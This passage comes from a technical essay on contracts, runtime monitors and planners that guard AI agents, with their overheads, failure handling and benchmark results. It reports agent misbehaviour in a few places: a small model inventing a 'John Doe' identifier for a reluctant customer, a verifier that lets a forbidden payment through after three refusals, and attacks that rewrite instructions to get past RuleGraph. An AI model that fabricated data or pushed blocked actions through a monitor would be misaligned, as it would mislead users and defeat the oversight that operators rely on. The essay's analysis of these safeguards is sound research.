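The extra demand may not matter. Liskov and Wing's rule has to work for a component that many programs will use in situations nobody can foresee, while a replanned subgoal runs once, in a situation the checker can examine. The checker can test whether the agent has permission to write to the drive. The missing documents are more serious, because the next step deletes the originals. If that step's precondition is only that "the export has finished", the company will lose the documents.

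"Deliver no less" also applies to side effects if the postcondition includes a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. A replacement that changes something it should have left alone then delivers less than the original, even if its copies are good. An export that makes the customer list readable to the whole company would fail under such a condition, but it would pass if nobody had written one.

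### Plans built from sub-plans

Soteria verifies a parent plan by relying on the contracts of its sub-plans, without examining the sub-plans themselves. He et al. found that plans were simpler with sub-plans, with a median of 8 stages instead of 11, and that 48.5% passed verification at the first attempt, compared with 23.3% without them. The remaining errors were also easier to fix, because the main problem was syntax mistakes rather than specification violations that required redesigning the plan.

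The parent's proof is sound only if each sub-plan satisfies its contract, which depends on the tools' contracts being accurate. Some plans also contain steps in which a language model makes a choice, such as selecting flights for a group. The proof assumes the model selects at least one flight and every selected flight has enough seats. Soteria checks both conditions at run time, lets the model retry a limited number of times, and halts if the selection still fails.

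The parent plan also has to handle every outcome a sub-plan's contract allows. If the contract for a cancellation sub-plan allows the reservation to end up either cancelled or unchanged, the parent plan can't always follow it with a refund that requires a cancelled reservation. Soteria's planning language therefore has separate branches for when a sub-plan succeeds and when it stops without completing its task.

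Policies that span several sub-plans are harder to check. Suppose an airline caps the total compensation per customer, and two sub-plans each pay less than the cap but together exceed it. The parent's proof doesn't include the calls inside the sub-plans, so checking it apparently can't reveal the violation unless the sub-plans' contracts mention the amounts. SpecMonitor has the full trace at run time and could enforce the cap if someone has written a formula for it. This is another reason to keep a monitor even when every plan has a proof.

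### Looking for harmful combinations

RuleGraph, the robot planner from October 2026, searches directly for hazards that arise when individually acceptable parts of a user's instruction are combined. A language model first labels the parts. If RuleGraph then finds a hazardous combination, it removes the smallest set of parts needed to break it. If it can't identify that set, it removes every part involved.

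Suppose a user asks a robot to hang a towel over a heater, switch the heater on and water the plants. Dropping either the towel step or the heater step prevents a fire, and the robot can still water the plants. But the user may care which step is dropped, even though both removals are equally small. In the database example, dropping either deletion saves the records, but only the live deletion makes room in the customer table.

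RuleGraph writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then merges the plans two at a time and checks each merged plan against both sets of rules. Taheri and colleagues explain that joining two safe plans end to end might not produce a safe one. One of their rules is that the robot must never touch a person while holding a knife. A plan that only picks up the knife obeys this rule, and so does a plan that only touches someone's shoulder, but a robot that carries out the first and then the second breaks it.

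The merging seems to help. When Taheri and colleagues replaced it with a single planning stage that handled all the rules at once, the system handled 65 of 97 instructions correctly, down from 81. On another 70 instructions, all harmful, RuleGraph handled 69 correctly and let no attacks through. They then tested each system against an attack that could read the system's internal decisions and rewrite the instruction accordingly. RuleGraph still blocked all 70, while the three other defences let 4 to 7 through.

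These results are good evidence for the whole design, but not for the search for combinations, which Taheri and colleagues did not test separately. Most of their 97 instructions contain a single harmful request, so they mainly test whether RuleGraph can find that request.

RuleGraph also benefits from receiving the whole instruction before it plans. An agent that invents subgoals as it works would have to compare each new one with everything it has already done. Twenty subgoals form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations, far too many to check one by one with a language model. An invariant avoids this problem because the monitor tests it on the current state, which reflects all the earlier steps.

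### When separate checks are enough

Checking one subgoal at a time is enough if avoiding the harm can be expressed as an invariant that every action preserves. For example, if every old record exists somewhere at the start and no action may change that, they all still exist somewhere at the end, regardless of how many subgoals the agent adds or their order. Hoare used the same reasoning for the loop in the division program. Separate checks are also enough when the subgoals have nothing in common, for instance when each one tidies a different table and they share no budget.

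Subgoal contracts are not enough when the requirement is that something eventually happens. In another version of Phan-Minh's garage, software drives the customers' cars. It prevents collisions by stopping a car whenever something is in its way, which requires no knowledge of the other cars' plans. But a car trying to back out of a space could wait forever while a stream of other cars passes, each driving correctly.

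To solve this, the software reserves the area behind the waiting car so no new car can enter it. To prove that every working car eventually gets back to its owner, Phan-Minh counts the cars between it and the exit. The count never rises, because cars can't overtake, and it keeps falling as the cars ahead park, leave or break down and get towed away. The argument depends on the layout of the whole garage, so no check on a single car could replace it.

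The same is true of the database. If the agent has deleted the archive copy, the invariant will protect the live records by blocking every proposal to delete them. The customer table will stay full until the agent makes a new plan that archives the records again.

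## What checking costs at run time

The invariant that every old record must be in the live table or the archive takes one line to write, but checking it means looking up 1,200 records. A monitor that does this before each of 200 actions makes 240,000 lookups, mostly before actions that don't involve those records.

Binary search is a more extreme case. To find an item in a sorted list, a program compares it with the middle item, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With a million items this takes about 20 comparisons, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The precondition is that the list is sorted, and checking this by comparing each item with the next takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many as the search. With the check switched on, binary search is no faster than looking through the whole list.

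The same test adds little work elsewhere. Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and checking the order afterwards takes about one million more, or 5%.

### Running fewer checks

One response is to switch off some checks in production, as Eiffel's levels allow. The default level keeps only preconditions, which is the wrong choice for binary search because the precondition is the slow check. If the search finds the item, checking the postcondition takes one comparison, between the item at the reported position and the one wanted. If the search reports that the item is absent, confirming this takes a million comparisons, as checking the precondition does. So it makes more sense to choose checks by how long they take than by their type.

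Another way to reduce the overhead is sampling. If the program tests the order on one search in 1,000, the check adds an average of about 1,000 comparisons per search, still 50 times as many as the search itself. To cut the overhead to 10%, it can test only one search in 500,000. Sampling is useful for a bug that keeps recurring, since some sampled call will eventually expose it. It is much less useful when an agent is about to delete the only copy of something, because a check that runs one time in 100 will miss that deletion 99% of the time.

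Checking only what changed is often better. If a program inserts one item into a sorted list, comparing the item with its two neighbours is enough to confirm that the list is still sorted, and later searches need no check. In the database example, the monitor can look up records only when an action would delete them, which takes 1,200 lookups for the whole deletion instead of 240,000. This works only if every change goes through the monitor. If a script running under another account can also delete records, the invariant may already be false when the monitor relies on it.

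Finally, a proof can make a check unnecessary. If a program searches the output of a proved sorting routine immediately after sorting, it doesn't need to check that the output is sorted. Similarly, Soteria's strict mode skips SpecMonitor's checks against the policy formulas because the agent can't depart from its verified plan. In the usual mode, the proof saves no checks.

### Contracts between modules in Racket

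Some of the most thorough measurements of contract overhead come from the programming language Racket. A type declares what kind of value something is, such as a whole number or a list of names. Racket supports gradual typing, which lets programmers write a program without types and add them later, one module (roughly, one file) at a time. Whenever a value passes between a typed and an untyped module, a contract checks that it has the declared type.

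*Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) timed 12 programs of 2 to 16 modules, using a typed and an untyped version of every module. It timed every possible combination of these versions 30 times. A program with n modules has 2ⁿ combinations, so six modules give 64 and sixteen give 65,536. The table shows running times for eight of the programs as multiples of the time with no types.

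| Program | Modules | All modules typed | Slowest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| sieve | 2 | 0.99 | 114 |
| morse-code | 4 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| lnm | 6 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| suffixtree | 6 | 0.72 | 105 |
| snake | 8 | 0.92 | 122 |
| tetris | 9 | 0.97 | 117 |
| gregor | 13 | 1.22 | 4.7 |
| quad | 16 | 13.3 | 56 |

The slowdown from checking varies widely. In suffixtree, which finds the longest substring two strings share, adding types to the module for labels makes the program 88 times slower. Adding types to a second module raises the slowdown to 104 times, and adding them to three more barely reduces it. With types in all six modules, the program is faster than it was with none.

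When Takikawa and colleagues profiled the slowest mixture of each program, ten of the 12 spent at least 80% of their time on contracts. On average, about a fifth of the checking time went to confirming that true-or-false tests returned true or false. Each of these checks is trivial, but values crossed the boundary so often that the checks took a lot of time in total.

"Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?" (Takikawa et al., 2016) concluded that sound gradual typing, in which the program enforces the types, was dead with the technology of the time. That was perhaps too pessimistic, because the programs were fairly small and Racket's compiler made no attempt to reduce the overhead of contracts.

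*Collapsible Contracts* (Feltey, Greenman and colleagues, 2018) traces some of the worst cases to checks that pile up. Racket enforces a contract on a changeable list by putting a wrapper around it that checks each value going in or out. If the list crosses the same boundary again, it gets another wrapper, which repeats the same checks. In the paper's example, a routine sorts points, each a pair of whole numbers, and every swap adds two wrappers to each of the two points. Sorting 1,000 points took 11,793 comparisons. Each comparison reads four numbers, so about 47,000 checks should have been enough, but the program made 134,741,104.

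Feltey and colleagues merge the wrappers, dropping redundant checks but keeping the information about blame. Keeping only the first wrapper would be wrong, because different wrappers may blame different modules for a failure. They tested the method on 20 programs in 6,851 mixtures. The best cases in two programs became 275 and 35 times faster, and no mixture became more than 14% slower. Three other programs still had slowdowns of more than 100 times, caused by wrappers on objects and classes, which the method didn't yet cover. Run-time overhead remained high for most of the programs.

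Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2017), in *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead*, found that an experimental just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while it runs, greatly reduced the overhead on the 2016 benchmarks. Verification tools have also proved many of these contracts in advance, so the program never has to check them. Much of the original overhead therefore came from checks that could not fail or had already passed.

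### Monitoring Java programs

An agent's monitor usually has to follow the order of events, which Racket's contracts don't do. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, measured the overhead of this kind of monitoring in 1,544 open-source Java projects. They ran the projects' own tests with and without JavaMOP, a tool that checked 160 rules about the correct use of Java's standard library. One rule is that when several parts of a program running at once share a list, the program must lock the list before going through it and keep it locked until it has finished.

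With monitoring, the tests took 23.6 times as long on average and 7.9 times as long in the median project. In the worst case they took about 5,000 times as long, and monitoring added 28.7 hours to one project's tests. The typical delay was modest in absolute terms, with the median project's tests going from 2 seconds to 23. In 41% of the projects, monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, a delay that earlier researchers had considered acceptable during testing.

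These multiples probably overstate the overhead for a long-running program. Instrumentation, which inserts the code that reports events to the monitor, took about 60% of the monitoring time. A deployed program goes through this once, when it starts, but a two-second test repeats it on every run. Guan and Legunsen managed to instrument 1,279 of the projects beforehand, and the overhead fell by a factor of eight on average.

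They also recorded 3.4 billion traces and found that 99.87% of them repeated a path through the program that JavaMOP had already checked against the same rule. These repeats can't reveal a new bug during testing, so skipping them could save a lot of work. A related approach is to re-monitor only what a code change could have affected. *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification* (Jiang, Guan and colleagues, April 2026) presents a recent version of this.

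An agent's monitor can't save time this way. If an agent makes two refunds through the same sequence of calls, the second also pays out real money, so the monitor has to check it too.

### Coded checks on agents

In the Racket and Java programs, the guarded step is often a single operation that takes far less than a millionth of a second, so even a fast check can take longer than the step itself. An agent's step is much slower because a language model has to generate it. In Soteria's airline tests, for example, the model carrying out the plan typically took 0.6 to 1.6 seconds per turn of the conversation, depending on the model.

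Xiao and colleagues timed ContrAgent's check before each tool call on a laptop:

| Benchmark | Contracts checked | Median time | Slowest 1% of calls took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | 38 to 65 | 0.10 ms | 0.27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 8 to 14 | 0.16 ms | 0.93 ms |
| τ²-bench | 43 | 0.59 ms | 1.38 ms |

AgentDojo has the fewest contracts of the three, but its checks are not the fastest, presumably because they compare values in the proposed call with everything that earlier tools returned. Checking time seems to depend more on what each predicate has to read than on the number of predicates.

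For comparison, Xiao and colleagues give approximate times per call of 50 ms for a trained classifier, 100 ms for a guardrail product called LlamaFirewall, and 500 ms for a filter that uses a language model. They measured only ContrAgent themselves, so the other figures are rough. But the language-model filter takes about 3,000 times as long as ContrAgent's 0.16 ms, and hardware differences are unlikely to explain much of that gap.

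ContrAgent's check also doesn't slow down as the session gets longer, because it keeps only the part of each formula that still has to be satisfied and never has to look back at earlier steps. For example, if the rule is that no refund may happen before a policy check, the remaining formula becomes "true" as soon as the policy check happens. SpecMonitor searches the recorded trace again at each call, so its work grows with the trace, although an index limits the search to formulas that mention the proposed tool. This growth hardly matters in tasks of at most 100 steps.

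The comparison is less one-sided over a whole task. On SOPBench, the agent without any procedure took a median of 1.96 seconds per task. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds (7%), putting the procedure in the prompt added 0.905 seconds (46%), and having a second model judge each call added 1.34 seconds (68%). ContrAgent could run more than a thousand checks in its added time, so most of that time must have another cause, most likely that the model sometimes has to try again after a blocked call.

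Blocking can also save time. He et al. found that the median step in the airline tests took about 1 second with SpecMonitor and 2.5 seconds without it, using GPT-5.4-mini. The longest steps fell from about 15 seconds to 9. They attribute this to the monitor stopping mistakes early, before the agent had to recover from them. Adding SpecMonitor lowered the cost of a task from $0.149 to $0.125 with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from $0.120 to $0.134 with Gemini 3 Flash. These results suggest that the checks themselves add almost no overhead, but not that a monitor generally makes agents faster.

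### The price of planning

Soteria's large expense is the plan. The table shows the average cost per task, with the cost without a guardrail in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.125 ($0.031) | $0.154 ($0.036) | $0.033 ($0.045) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.134 ($0.020) | $0.132 ($0.031) | $0.037 ($0.212) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.132 ($0.076) | $0.195 ($0.074) | $0.083 ($0.341) |
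| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.796 ($0.318) | $0.640 ($0.370) | $0.431 ($0.972) |

With Opus 4.6, an airline task costs two and a half times as much with Soteria as without it. Over 10,000 requests, the difference is $4,780. The customer also waits longer. Opus typically spent 2.67 seconds per turn on planning, compared with 1.56 seconds on carrying out the plan, and in the slowest 1% of turns planning took about 8 seconds or more.

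Most of the added cost comes from writing plans rather than proving them. With GPT-5.4-mini, using an unverified plan raised the cost of an airline task from $0.031 to $0.102. Verification raised it to $0.150, presumably because the model has to rewrite the plans that fail.

Soteria is more expensive on the airline and shop tasks because it writes a new plan each time the customer says something. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and Soteria was cheaper on them with all four models. He et al. attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps, but some of it may be work the agent didn't do. With Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, the agent wrote 62 files under Soteria and 281 without it.

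Dividing the cost by the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly and without a violation gives a fairer comparison. With Opus 4.6, a safe success on the airline tasks cost about $0.90 with Soteria and $0.61 without a guardrail. On the shop tasks, Soteria was slightly cheaper, at $0.71 compared with $0.80, because it succeeded almost twice as often. On Toolathlon, a safe success cost $2.32 with Soteria and $8.38 without a guardrail. Even when completed tasks with violations count as successes, the unguarded agent cost $3.22 per success on Toolathlon.

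Planning could take less computation if the system reused plans. For example, many customers want to cancel a reservation, and the plan for one cancellation is probably close to the plan for the next. He et al. leave this for future work. Reuse would help least with subgoals that an agent invents for a single task, since there is no earlier plan to reuse.

### A budget for 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions at 5 seconds each, including the model call and the tool. Without any checking, the task takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The table shows the effect of adding four kinds of check. All the times are assumptions, but the one for coded predicates is slightly longer than ContrAgent's median on τ²-bench.

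| Check | Assumed time | Added to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coded predicates before each action | 0.02 ms per predicate | 0.2 seconds |
| One database query before each action | 20 ms | 4 seconds |
| One model-based judge before each action | 1.5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| A person approves 4 of the actions | 2 minutes each | 8 minutes |

The 10,000 coded tests together add 0.02% to the running time, and an operator could use ten times as many without noticing. So there is little reason to switch off or sample coded predicates that read only the trace. In Racket, by contrast, trivial checks made programs 100 times slower.

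The judge adds 30%, and its cost in tokens depends on what it reads. Suppose the policy takes up 2,000 tokens and each action adds 500 to the trace. If the judge sees only the policy and the proposed action, it reads 200 × 2,500 = 500,000 tokens over the task. If it also sees the whole trace, the trace alone comes to:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 10 million tokens

Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the bill may not rise twentyfold. Without the trace, a judge checking a payment can't detect that it is the fourth on the same invoice.

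A judge can be quite cheap if it is given little to read. In Soteria's comparison, NeMo Guardrails gave the judge only the policy and the proposed call with its arguments. With Opus 4.6, this raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.318 to $0.332 and lowered the cost of shop tasks. The agent completed fewer shop tasks, though, so some of that saving probably came from it giving up earlier.

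Selective checking is still worthwhile when judges do the checks. If only 30 of the 200 actions change anything outside the agent, judging those 30 takes 45 seconds instead of 5 minutes. The operator has to be careful about which actions to skip, because reading a confidential file changes nothing outside the agent but may be the first step in leaking it.

The binary search problem also arises when a predicate has to read the state of the world. A query that looks up one reservation takes milliseconds. But if the live table held ten million records, and comparing it with the copy saved at the start took 30 seconds, doing this before every action would add 100 minutes to a 17-minute task. The monitor can apply the old remedies by looking up only the records that the next action would change and leaving the full comparison until the agent reports the subgoal done.

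Human approval takes the most time of any item in the table, although it covers only four actions. The estimate of two minutes per approval is optimistic because it assumes that somebody is waiting to respond. If each request sits unread for half an hour, the four approvals add two hours. An operator can reduce this delay by grouping requests, so that a manager approves the deletion of all 1,200 old records once instead of in batches. The database account can then limit the agent to only those records without further model calls or human time.

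## What happens when a check fails

When a monitor or manager refuses an action, the task is still unfinished, so the operator needs a rule for what happens next. Suppose the agent is deleting the 1,200 old records in batches of 100. After seven batches, the monitor finds that the archive has no readable copy of the next 100 records, so the precondition for the eighth batch is false.

| Response | In the example | What makes it safe |
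|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | Delete the batch and record the failure | The harm is small or repairable, and somebody reads the log |
| Stop | Leave 700 records deleted and 500 in place | The half-finished state is harmless |
| Retry | Attempt the same batch again | The cause is temporary, and repeating the step does no damage |
| Replan | Archive the remaining 500 again, then delete them | The new plan starts from the actual state and passes its own checks |
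| Undo | Copy the 700 records back | Every effect has a reverse that works |
| Ask a person | Wait for the database manager | The manager answers in time, and the monitor repeats the check afterwards |

Logging alone is clearly wrong here, because the batch would destroy the only copies. Stopping is fine for a while, since every record still exists somewhere. An operator can also combine responses, such as allowing two retries before the agent has to stop and ask.

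### Rescue and retry in Eiffel

In Eiffel, a failed assertion raises an exception, which a routine can handle in a `rescue` clause. The clause can repair the cause and execute `retry`, which reruns the routine's body from the start. If the clause ends without `retry`, the routine fails and its caller receives an exception, which it can handle in the same way. A routine therefore can't catch an error and then return as if it had succeeded.

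Before a retry, the clause has to restore both the precondition and the class invariant, because the body relies on them. If the routine fails instead, the clause only has to restore the invariant, so that other code can still use the object. For the eighth batch, this would mean restarting the archive service and checking the copies before trying again. If that doesn't work, the agent should make sure each record is in the live table or the archive and report that the subgoal failed.

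Retrying can do damage when the body has effects outside the program. If a payment request times out after the bank has already paid, a second request makes the bank pay again unless it recognises the repeat. Giving each payment an identifier lets the bank do so. IronFleet's specification left out this kind of duplicate handling.

### Who is to blame

The right response to a failed check depends on which party broke the contract. If an archive tool receives a valid request and returns a bad copy, retrying or switching tools may help. If the agent sent the wrong records, another tool will fail too, so the agent has to change its plan.

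Under Meyer's rule, the client is to blame for a false precondition and the supplier for a false postcondition. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) extended this rule to programs that pass functions to one another. Suppose module A gives module B a function that calculates discounts. The contract requires B to supply a positive price and the function to return a discount no larger than that price. The program can't test every possible price when A hands over the function, so it wraps the function and checks each call as it happens. B is to blame if it supplies a price of −5. If it supplies 20 and the function returns 30, A is to blame, even though the failure occurs while B is running.

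Suppose an agent schedules a script to run overnight. If the scheduler runs the script at the agreed time with the agreed files, and the script deletes the wrong ones, the agent is at fault. The monitor can establish this only if it records who supplied the script and on what terms.

### The four modes of C++26

C++, one of the most widely used programming languages, has contracts in its new standard, C++26. According to Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, the standards committee finished the technical work in March 2026 and was preparing the text for a final international ballot. GCC 16.1, a version of a major C++ compiler released on 30 April 2026, already supports them. Whoever builds the program chooses one of four modes:

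| Mode | Tests the condition | Calls a violation handler | What the program does after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | Continues |
| Observe | Yes | Yes | Continues |
| Enforce | Yes | Yes | Stops |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | No | Stops immediately |

Users can supply the handler's code, for example to write a log entry. In enforce mode, the handler can usually keep the program running by throwing an exception (wrocpp 2026, a C++ site). Other code can then attempt a recovery, much as in Eiffel.

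Choosing the mode outside the source code lets the same contract serve several purposes. A company can observe violations in a new system until it has corrected the badly written conditions, then enforce the rest. But a programmer who writes a precondition to keep out a dangerous value can't be sure the program will check it. think-cell's *Trip Report* lists being able to turn contracts off as a pitfall. *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?* describes further concerns about semantics, safety, deployment and teaching, and notes that proposals to address some of them had not reached consensus.

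In February 2025, the committee voted 100 to 14, with 12 abstentions, to add contracts. It later voted 114 to 12, with 3 abstentions, for the finished standard, and Sutter attributes the opposition mainly to contracts.

Google's experience is good evidence that enforcement can work in live services. The company added checks to the standard C++ library across hundreds of millions of lines of code, including checks that prevent programs from reading past the end of a list. Sutter reports an average slowdown of 0.3%, over 1,000 bugs fixed and a 30% fall in the rate of one common type of crash. Only five services opted out entirely. Stopping a program when a check fails is probably tolerable there because another copy of the service can usually handle the next request.

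Observe mode is useful in a trial of an agent because the operator can count false alarms without interrupting anyone's work, but it doesn't prevent an irreversible deletion. Operators could use observe mode for actions that only read data and enforce the contracts on the rest, provided the agent can't change the setting.

### When stopping was the harm

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the units that measured the rocket's movement and orientation. Their software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the 16-bit maximum of 32,767, and nothing in the program handled the resulting error.

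The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit stopped within 72 milliseconds for the same reason and began sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

The number that caused the error on Ariane 5 was a by-product of aligning the inertial reference unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. The alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight only because Ariane 4 had required it. Logging the error and continuing would therefore probably have saved the rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal", and suggested that the units could have continued to supply their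 best estimates.

Shutting down would have been reasonable if a component had broken at random, because the backup would almost certainly have been working. But both units ran the same software, so a design error disabled both. The same could happen if an operator replaces a blocked agent with another copy of the same model. An agent may also mistake a tool's error message for a result, as happened with the diagnostic data.

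### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Engineers had examined seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They had concluded that the unprotected variable that caused the failure could not get too large, which was true on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse error. They argued that the conversion routine should have stated the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. Tests might have exposed a violation. More importantly, in their view, any competent quality team would have checked every call against the precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 didn't satisfy it.

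In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) replied that this depended on a long chain of events. The programmers had to write the condition correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise then had to read the code, pick out this condition among many, and know Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had deliberately left out of the unit's specification. Tests based on that specification would have missed the problem for the same reason.

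Even the proposed precondition was wrong. It checked a value that was already an integer, but the error occurred while the program was producing that integer. It also allowed negative numbers of any size. Garlington thought a realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without contracts, and the Inquiry Board found that simulating the flight with the real unit would have exposed it.

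The disagreement narrowed somewhat in an online exchange. Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, agreed that clear interface requirements are valuable but found the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel answered that contracts by themselves are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing it. Ladkin (1998) thought Garlington's critique was broadly correct and called the fault a requirements error, but still wanted a language that makes programmers state such assumptions explicitly.

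Garlington's argument about prevention is the stronger one. A written precondition would have made the mistake easier to find, but someone would still have had to compare it with the new trajectory. If the check had stayed on during the flight, it would have raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. The contract would have identified the fault more precisely, but the rocket would still have been lost in the same way.

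### Small models after a refusal

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how agents respond when a verifier refuses an action. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 online-shop tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task three times in each of three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 runs:

- **No verifier:** The model calls tools directly.
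- **Triad:** The model makes a plan, proposes an action and then checks it against general rules.
- **Triad-Safety:** The check also includes the company's written policy.

The same model does the planning, acting and checking. If the check refuses an action, the model receives the reason and can propose another. After three refusals in one turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage completed without a violation in brackets.

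| Model and tasks | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0) | 25.3 (0.7) | 23.3 (0.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 (0.0) | 20.0 (0.0) | 21.5 (0.6) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7) | 26.0 (5.3) | 25.3 (4.7) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 (2.6) | 5.5 (4.4) | 5.5 (2.9) |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success was below 5% in most settings. The two setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, though the planning step used some of these. Recovery rates after an intervention ranged from nearly zero to 21%. They conclude that agents often can't find a compliant alternative even when they know what they did wrong.

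Safe success was just as low without a verifier, at 0% to 2.6%, so the verifier can't be the main cause. With GLM-4-9B, adding a verifier raised safe success slightly in all four comparisons. Refusals didn't reduce overall completion much either. Agents completed 21.3% of runs with no refusals or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with refusals but no tool errors, and 7.7% of runs with both. The nearly zero recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks is based on only three safety refusals.

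The three-refusal rule would be a serious flaw in a deployed monitor, because an agent could get a forbidden payment through by proposing it three times. It made little difference here, since only 28 runs reached the limit and only one of those completed its task. The verifier returned the same objection all three times in these runs, so further retries would probably not have helped.

The measure of violations is a bigger problem. An audit program found invented or otherwise unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. If the verifier stopped 94% of all violations, a run would need about 40 attempted violations to have a 90% chance of at least one getting through. The verifiers averaged only one or two refusals per run, so the 94%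 figure must leave out most of what the audit counted.

The audit may also have been too strict. Sah and colleagues count any identifier that doesn't come from retrieved data as a violation. Taken literally, this would include an order number the customer typed. Dantas and colleagues treat the study's central finding as the most consequential in their survey, but say it needs independent replication.

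### Why Soteria's monitor did better

He and colleagues found a much better result when they added SpecMonitor to Soteria on 50 airline tasks. The safe success rate rose from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. The completion rate, ignoring violations, rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini. With Gemini, the monitor therefore eliminated violations in the equivalent of 12 tasks without reducing the number completed.

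One possible explanation is that Soteria helps the model after a refusal. It shows the model a flowchart of the remaining steps and removes branches as results arrive. For example, if a booking is 26 hours old and the limit for cancelling is 24, only the branch for declining the request remains. After a blocked call, the model can look for a permitted alternative in the flowchart. If there isn't one, it has to work out its own response from the reason for the block.

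AgentSpec also blocks actions but has no such plan, so comparing it with Soteria gives a rough idea of how much the guidance matters. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec raised safe success from 34% to 50% and completion from 48% to 60%, matching Soteria's completion rate. This model apparently recovered fairly well without a plan. With AgentSpec, Gemini's safe success rose only from 28% to 36%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 30% to 26%. Soteria did much better with both models. Guidance may explain much of that difference, but AgentSpec also let more violations through.

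Differences in the models and scoring probably explain more of the gap between the two studies. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini were more capable, safely completing 34% and 28% of the airline tasks without any guardrail, compared with less than 1% for the two small models. He and colleagues also scored them against the same formulas that SpecMonitor enforces, whereas the other study's audit counted violations that its verifier had missed. SpecMonitor also evaluates those formulas in code and never allows a blocked action after three refusals. Running it with and without the flowchart on the same model would show how much the guidance contributes.

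### Undoing the work and trying another plan

Another approach comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an older design in which a programmer writes the agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) attaches a "safety shield" to a plan. The shield checks a formula before each command. If the command would violate the formula, the shield blocks it, reverses what the plan has done so far and tries another plan for the same goal. It records which plans have failed, so it can't repeat them forever.

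If the plan has carried out actions a₁ to aₙ, the agent restores the earlier state with:

opposite(aₙ), …, opposite(a₂), opposite(a₁)

The order matters because a later action may depend on an earlier one. The developer has to supply the list of opposites.

In one example, a rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility, and the formula requires low radiation throughout. The rover detects high radiation at a point on the shorter route, so it returns to its starting point and takes the longer route. Returning restores the rover's position but doesn't remove the radiation it has already received.

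Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that some actions have no opposite action that would undo them, and they treat this as making the retry less likely to succeed. For an agent that sends messages or spends money, the action itself may be the harm. In their experiments, they demonstrate the method on the rover and measure the method's overhead, but they don't measure how often recovery works.

Undoing everything can also discard useful work. SAGE, the household-robot planner, keeps the completed steps and rewrites only the rest of the failed subgoal. When Bui and colleagues injected failures partway through tasks, SAGE and the planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan recovered every time, but the other planners used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model calls as SAGE. SAGE leaves later subgoals unchanged, which is safe only if the repaired subgoal still produces the conditions they depend on.

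### Effects that cannot be undone

In the database example, the agent can copy the 700 deleted records back from the archive. But if each deletion triggered a closing notice, the agent can't unsend them. It can only send corrections, which database programmers would call compensating actions. Restoring the records might also trigger 700 welcome messages, so the agent needs to check the undo steps as carefully as the original ones.

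Sometimes finishing is safer than stopping or undoing. If the agent has withdrawn $500 from one account and a check blocks the deposit into another, the money is in neither account. The agent should test the deposit's requirements before withdrawing the money. A useful postcondition for the whole subgoal is that both changes happen or neither does. Soteria's cancellation sub-plan has a similar condition.

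When a step can't be undone, the agent should do as much of the other work as possible first. It can copy all 1,200 records, check every copy and turn off the automatic notices before deleting anything. It can then delete ten records and inspect the results, which limits the damage if the contract has left something out. This doesn't help with a single large payment, where the first irreversible step is the whole subgoal.

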